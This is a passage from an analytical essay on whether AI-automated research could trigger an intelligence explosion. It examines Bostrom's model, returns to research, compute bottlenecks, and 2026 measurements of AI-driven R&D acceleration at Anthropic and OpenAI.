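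Solomonoff did not expect a literal infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted that the research community would become at least 100 times as large within the 11 years. The weaker assumption is that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom allowed the difficulty to change:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

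Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (R) is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence (I), so intelligence grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R.

If the system does nearly all the work on itself, O is proportional to I. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels out the growing effort and intelligence grows only linearly, as Benthall (2017) pointed out in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* covers all these cases by making dI/dt proportional to a power of I. Intelligence reaches infinity in finite time only if the exponent is greater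 than 1.

Bostrom's worked example uses falling recalcitrance, R = 1/I. He sets the effort at 1 + I, where 1 is the constant contribution of the outside world and I is the system's own. With a constant k for the pace (not Yudkowsky's k), the equation becomes:

dI/dt = k·I(1 + I)

While the system contributes almost nothing, I simply grows exponentially. Bostrom assumed that it doubles every 18 months in that period, which makes k equal to ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month. If the clock starts at the crossover, where I = 1 and the system contributes as much as everyone else, the solution is:

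I/(1 + I) = ½ · 2^(t/18), with t in months

For I = 2, the left side is 2/3, so 2^(t/18) is 4/3 and t is 7.5 months. As I goes to infinity, the left side approaches 1, and t approaches 18 months.

| Intelligence (crossover = 1) | Months after the crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 14.9 |
| 16 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | just under 18 |
| infinity | 18 |

The result depends on the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. To support it, Bostrom supposed that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought roughly matched Moore's law combined with software advances. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, since the research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Hoffman notes that Bostrom had acknowledged in a footnote that chip makers seemed to be using more and more resources. Thorstad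 also argues that capacity is not the same as intelligence. The best chips gained 33 million times as many transistors in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad's point about effort is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument than his point about intelligence. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold. Yearly effort grew only eighteenfold, so the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were the same thing as capacity, recalcitrance would have fallen almost in inverse proportion to intelligence, and Bostrom's explosion would still happen.

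Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If those gains are the right measure of intelligence, each equal step has taken more effort than the one before. What Bostrom calls recalcitrance has then been rising, and his equation does not give even exponential growth in intelligence.

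### Returns to research

The answer depends so much on how one measures intelligence that several recent models track software efficiency instead, meaning how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. Ord finds this a clever way to avoid the measurement problem, but points out that it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

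Returns to research, or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, so efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, which halves the time needed for a given amount of work. But cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. With twice as many researchers doing that work, it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

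If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12, 14.3, 17 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

The threshold is r = 1. Above it, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is 41 months for r = 2. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so automation alone is not enough to accelerate progress. The speed explosion is the extreme case in which every doubling takes the same amount of work, so r is infinite and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

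By Thorstad's figures, chips had an r of roughly 5, since capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while yearly research effort doubled about four times. But this figure is for hardware, and each new generation of chips also required new factories.

Progress can speed up greatly for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every year with human researchers, and then AI takes over and does ten times as much work. With r = 0.5, the next four doublings take 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months, a sixteenfold gain in a year and a half. The first year would look like an intelligence explosion to anyone living through it, but the fifth doubling takes 19 months, longer than a doubling took when people did the work.

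Ord derives the same condition from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With AI researchers on fixed hardware, L is proportional to A, so the right side of the equation is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. When λ is 1, this is the same condition as r > 1.

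### How long each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers have to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. The steps in AI development may last months or years.

If each round of progress takes the same amount of time, the level cannot become infinite at a finite date, however much each round adds. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level, starting from 2. The next levels are 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. In continuous time, this rule reaches infinity at a finite date, but with one-year rounds the level after ten years is enormous and still finite.

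Progress can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit before it, so the generation times must add up to a finite total. They can approach zero without doing so. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 years and so on add up to about 1.64 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed the same dividing line in his own models of the speed explosion, where a quadratic speed-up is enough and a linear one is not.

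Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If generations shorten quickly enough, a gain of one unit per generation is sufficient, but otherwise growth doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain in each generation.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and developing better methods for training a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. With r = 2 and a first doubling of a year, the fifth doubling takes three months and the tenth about 16 days. If every doubling required a new model, and training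 one took three months, the formula would stop working after the fifth. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a long time, and Ord considers this the default outcome when the gain per round rises more than in proportion to the current level.

### A jump or a bend?

Most of these models predict that growth speeds up smoothly, so the growth figures would not show when the crossover happened. In Bostrom's model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 + I, where I is the system's contribution relative to everyone else's. When I is a tenth, growth is only 10 percent faster than it would be without the system's help, and at the crossover it is twice as fast. In the model, a system that starts at a tenth reaches the crossover after 44 months, compared with 60 without its own contribution, and its capability becomes infinite 18 months later.

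The returns model has a sharp threshold at r = 1. Because r describes how hard the research is, an AI doesn't cross the threshold by becoming more capable. If r is below 1 when AI takes over the research, progress will slow down until something raises r. If r is above 1, progress will speed up for as long as r stays there.

Near the threshold, it would be hard to tell which of these is happening. With r = 1.2 the first three doublings take 32 months, and with r = 0.8 they take 43, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. Ord adds that a rising growth rate does not prove that ability will become infinite at some finite date. If some measure of ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but stay finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period can neither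 confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

An infinity in the data might also be harmless. If engineers measure an AI by the average time between its mistakes, that time becomes infinite once the AI is perfectly reliable at some set of tasks, even though its share of correct answers has only reached 100 percent.

Ord thinks a four-phase trajectory is plausible. Ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially as AI shortens the generation time. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and then levels off.

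A sudden jump would need a large source of improvement that AI could use only after reaching a certain level. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might quickly read the whole internet or move to far more hardware. A participant in the reading group objected that developers could do both without a human-level AI, so they would probably have done so already. Developers now train models on vast amounts of internet text from the beginning, which supports the objection.

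Progress could follow a smooth curve and still be very fast. Ord notes that if automation made research ten times as fast, and the shape of the curve stayed the same, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

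## What could stop the acceleration?

In the models so far, progress keeps speeding up as long as r, the return on research effort, stays above 1. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that r could stay above 1 while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude: the claim needs much better evidence than its advocates have offered, good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold back a whole process, physical resources run out, and intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, not that one is physically impossible.

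### The burden of proof

Thorstad considers the claim that growth will stay exponential or hyperbolic extraordinary, meaning improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. A steep recent trend is not enough to support it, because steep trends often flatten. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model in which it reached infinity in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

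An advocate can answer that growth has accelerated sharply before. *Can Intelligence Explode?* repeats Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. A 15-year doubling time would have seemed extraordinary in 1700. But in Hanson's account, growth settled at a new steady rate after each jump, so the precedent is better evidence for a much faster economy than for one whose growth keeps accelerating.

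A better answer is that explosive growth follows from the returns model if r is above 1, so advocates don't have to assume it at the outset. Before anyone looks at data, an r of 1.3 is no stranger than an r of 0.7. Measuring r therefore meets part of the burden, but the advocate still has to show that r would stay above 1 for long enough. Thorstad's other reasons bear on that question.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

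Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish get harder to catch as the easy ones are taken. The number of drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Moore's law fits the same pattern, since the effort behind it rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, according to a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that Thorstad cites.

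Thorstad expects the productivity of AI researchers to fall too, because they would be looking for the same remaining discoveries as human researchers. He allows them one advantage, their ability to hold a lot of knowledge. Human researchers slow down partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute.

However, chip capacity kept doubling throughout those four decades because companies kept adding researchers and money. Falling productivity slows progress only if the research workforce grows too slowly to make up for it. Human workforces grow slowly, and the chip industry took 43 years to expand its research effort eighteenfold. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, argues that a company could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Since effective computing power grows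 about tenfold a year, a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers for the same money after a little over a year.

According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. This is a good reason to doubt that falling research productivity alone would stop the acceleration. But both growth rates include the effect of rising spending on chips each year. If the number of chips stays fixed, the AI workforce can grow only through better software, so the outcome depends on r.

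### How high is r?

In a 2025 study for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that software progress was probably fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, so fully automated research could produce much better systems within months.

Eth and Davidson also co-wrote a more recent assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper relies on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three excludes values below 1.

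Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They used the average estimate of r, about 1.39, and assumed that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. On these assumptions, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This calculation uses a λ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast, which is generous. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months, which is not very different. The value of r matters much more:

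| r | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time needed | Total improvement in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 7 | 14 months | about 130-fold |
| 1.39 | 12 | 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 20 | 3 years | about a million-fold |
| 1.07 | 51 | 7.6 years | about 2 million billion-fold |

The last row uses the central efficiency estimate from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. That estimate, an r of 1.07, is above the threshold, but software would have to improve by an enormous amount before the acceleration became dramatic. In practice, an r barely above 1 would differ little from one below it, though people often debate only whether r exceeds 1.

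Nobody has measured r well. Chan and colleagues note that the estimates come from years in which computing power was growing very fast, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the true r lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would make r higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate the number of researchers by counting authors on published papers, and economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year.

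In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return on research inputs at about 1, because both these inputs and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year. The inputs include chips for experiments as well as staff, so if the supply of chips stopped growing, the return on extra researchers alone would be lower.

### The slowest step

Thorstad takes an example from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, and engineers speed up the steps that take 90 of those seconds without limit. The remaining steps still take 10 seconds, so the program can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck like this is enough to slow an intelligence explosion. Some parts of AI software may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines,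 factories and power stations, which nobody can speed up thousands of times overnight.

The worry about software looks weaker than it did. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match the training performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. But they expect AI to be better at some improvements than others. Checking whether a change makes a model run faster takes much less computing power than checking whether a new design will work in a large model. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Growth would speed up and then stall unless AI also started to speed up the other work.

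The nine-tenths example assumes that the share of steps AI can't do stays the same. Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, lets that share shrink. He also objects to the usual practice of adding up researchers as if they were interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing.

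In his model, the most that unlimited AI labour could multiply research effort is:

(share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If extra work can't make up for any of the shortfall, σ is 0, and a remaining human share of one-tenth gives a ceiling of 10, as in the example from Aghion and his co-authors. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which gives a ceiling of about 370 when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and about 130,000 when it can do 99 percent.

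An explosion therefore requires both this ceiling and the supply of AI labour to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the ceiling, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. For the supply of labour he gets the 1.07 in the table above, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of them, so tasks that only people can do are probably not the main obstacle. Existing estimates also disagree most about the rate of efficiency progress, by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli sorted his simulations by this rate, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

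His result depends on AI continuing to take over the remaining tasks at the same proportional rate. If automation stopped with a few percent of tasks left, the ceiling would stop rising and growth would eventually stall. The model also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments.

Training time is another possible bottleneck, as a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this matters. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training and can make training more efficient, but no one knows how much these workarounds can help.

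Data may run short too. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, so developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at problems, which are checked automatically. This works well in mathematics, coding and much AI research, where an agent can quickly test a change, but it is harder where feedback is slow or costly, as in biology. *From AGI to ASI* adds that people will need tests of general ability that still work once AI has surpassed the people who write them. Without such tests, self-improvement might stall or make systems worse.

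### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. AI could supply millions of researchers with ideas, but they would have to share the same chips to test them. The research group Epoch AI argues that if experiments and insight are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until chips become the limit. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how complementary they are, but noted that such complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument in order to dispute it.

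Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce chips by adding researchers, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits what the laboratory can achieve, however many researchers it adds.

The limit is easy to calculate in the economists' standard formula. In a forum comment, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Starting from that split, unlimited researchers could multiply total research effort by at most:

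| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible gain in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.4-fold |
| 0.8 | 8.4-fold |
| 0.9 | 119-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The speedup depends on how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.7, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress only about three times as fast. If it is 0.9, they could make progress more than a hundred times as fast before the shortage of chips held them back, which would feel like an explosion to people at the time.

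The only direct estimates disagree on whether researchers and chips are good substitutes. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. They measured how far the companies shifted from staff to chips in response. One estimate was an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and chips are good substitutes.

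Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis on the assumption that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They conclude that in this case an explosion could happen only if research would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

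Neither figure deserves much confidence. Both come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of computing. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold for whether there is a limit.

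Without good measurements, people argue from how research works. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, and can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as researchers already do from very small models in some cases. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, and more efficient algorithms do not automatically help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-only explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow with the largest models, and that nobody knows whether they do. Whitfill suggests that the elasticity might fall as AI labour becomes abundant, in which case an explosion could start and then fade.

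Even a successful experiment may be of little use without more computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They also consider an extreme case in which the available training computing power caps the gains from better algorithms. If the cap is at an algorithm quality of 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 makes a model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing.

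### Does intelligence grow more slowly than its inputs?

Thorstad's fifth reason is based on the survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. The survey dates from 2022 and its examples are now mostly of historical interest, but the pattern has continued in modern AI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, models gain roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

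Linear growth on such a scale can still be fast. In chess, an Elo rating lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. In the same way, if each point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by a fixed percentage, linear gains in points would produce exponential gains in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate on its own if each point raised research productivity by about 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is lower, though they think the true figure is rising.

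Thorstad's objection therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion. But anyone who measures growth by software efficiency has to argue separately that more efficient software brings a matching gain in intelligence.

### Where does growth end?

The physical limits Thorstad describes come mainly from chips. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they carry too much power, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Politics can also limit resources. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

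Advocates agree that growth must end. Chan and colleagues write that r must eventually fall below 1, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* accepts that physics sets limits, though it adds that today's computers are very far from them. The expected path is an S-shaped curve, which rises ever more steeply and then levels off. This is a problem for the Singularity hypothesis only if the curve levels off before superintelligence. Von Foerster's model wrongly predicted an infinite population, but if United Nations projections are right, the world's population will still have grown about sevenfold between 1900 and 2100.

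The early part of an S-shaped curve gives very little indication of where it will level off. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially double every year, but one levels off at 1,000 and the other at a million. After five years they are at 31 and 32. After ten they are at about 510 and 1,020, and after twenty at about 1,000 and 510,000.

Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing used in the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade. It assumed that algorithms would become 1,000 times as efficient over the same period. Together these gains would amount to a ten-million-fold increase, about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-2 wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions in science and law. Another step of that size could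 plausibly lead to superintelligence, but nobody has shown that it would.

If AI had to rely on software alone, it would have less room to improve. Forethought's figure of a 1,000-fold gain is ten doublings. According to the table of values for r, that is enough for a tenfold speed-up if r is 1.9, but not if it is 1.39 or lower. The figure rests on Forethought's assumption that efficiency would keep its past ratio to the growth in computing, not on a physical limit.

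A limit on the ability of each system might not prevent superintelligence either. *From AGI to ASI* raises the possibility of running millions or billions of human-level systems, each much faster than a person, and argues that this would already amount to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than current ones. But those researchers would still compete for the same chips to run their experiments. And if Tadepalli is right about the students and Alec Radford, even 200 million competent researchers might never have the ideas that a single exceptional researcher would.

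## Has AI begun to accelerate its own development?

The available estimates of r come from years in which people did nearly all the research. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable models began to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, and one of them, Anthropic, let outsiders examine its internal data. The figures show that progress has sped up at Anthropic and that AI is probably the main reason. They are much weaker evidence on whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

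### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. It saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and algorithms, and it interviewed about 15 staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

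The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

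Recent AI progress may have sped up partly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new kind of model can raise the pace for a while without AI having done any of the research.

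Increased spending is another possible cause. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration but left open how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only one input, the computing power used for training. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's figures are consistent with that view. On its own version of the index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures across the industry since late 2024. The two indexes may not contain the same tests, however.

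METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

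### Longer and longer tasks

METR is best known for measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, then work out the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a task length of three hours can do half of the tasks that take a person three hours. The model itself may need only minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI lists these results:

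| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1. METR's original estimate was seven months. For the models from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

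Thorstad objected that growth in computing power is not growth in intelligence, and that measured performance rises only linearly. Task length seems to be the measure he said was missing, because it tracks what a model can do and grew more than a thousandfold in a little over three years.

It answers him only in part, because the shape of the growth depends on the scale. The length of task that models can complete doubles every few months, while the same models' scores on the Epoch index rise at a roughly steady rate. By Naam's account, a gain of about five points corresponds to one doubling of the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Progress is therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other, which is the difficulty Chalmers had with measures of intelligence. Nobody knows whether a 12-hour task takes four times as much ability as a three-hour task, which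 we would need to know to choose between the scales.

Task length is also a limited measure because a task that no human can do has no length in human hours. The measure can track AI as it approaches human ability, but it can't show that a system is orders of magnitude beyond people, which Thorstad's opponents need to demonstrate. It also covers only coding, a skill that the companies have worked especially hard to improve.

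Even for coding, the measure may be a poor guide to real work. Naam compared it with data that Google and OpenAI have released about their staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the agents managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he corrected OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. The lengths predicted from the index are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Another part comes from how the tests are marked. A summary in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

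Naam's comparison is also imperfect. If a fifth of requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a muddled instruction, no length reaches 80 percent success, so the answer depends heavily on his correction for these failures. His better point is that the real task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from the benchmark.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark's design cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. METR accepts that measurement is getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

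### What OpenAI's agents do without help

OpenAI looks at the tasks its researchers actually give AI agents instead of using benchmarks. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents working without help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

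Success varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run and 72 percent of technical questions, but only 29 percent of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25 percent of requests for code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they ask for as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

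The agents' total running time also rose over the year, from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. But these figures measure use rather than results, so a six-hour run that achieves nothing raises them as much as a successful one.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. In November, staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on safety and on the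 later stages of training credited people with all of them. The only staff who described developing ideas jointly with an agent were some of those who work on initial training. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them.

A sceptic can reasonably conclude that this is not yet recursive self-improvement. AI does a growing share of the labour, much as better programming tools did for earlier engineers, but people still direct every stage. Whether people stay in charge of the work depends on who is better at choosing what to try. One OpenAI researcher thought that people were still better at this, but was not at all confident that it would last.

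### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of that judgment. A model gets an AI research problem and decides which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out each experiment and reports back, so a model can't score higher by programming better. Each run has 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to attempt the same eight problems with the same coding agent, and compared each model with the best human attempt.

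The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, and the model did it at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95 percent interval for this ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be slight. The ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

Better research judgment could ease the shortage of chips that many people expect to stop a software explosion, because a researcher who learns as much from half the computing has in effect doubled their supply of chips. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, and the model's probability of an explosion driven by better research judgment alone rose from 51 to 88 percent.

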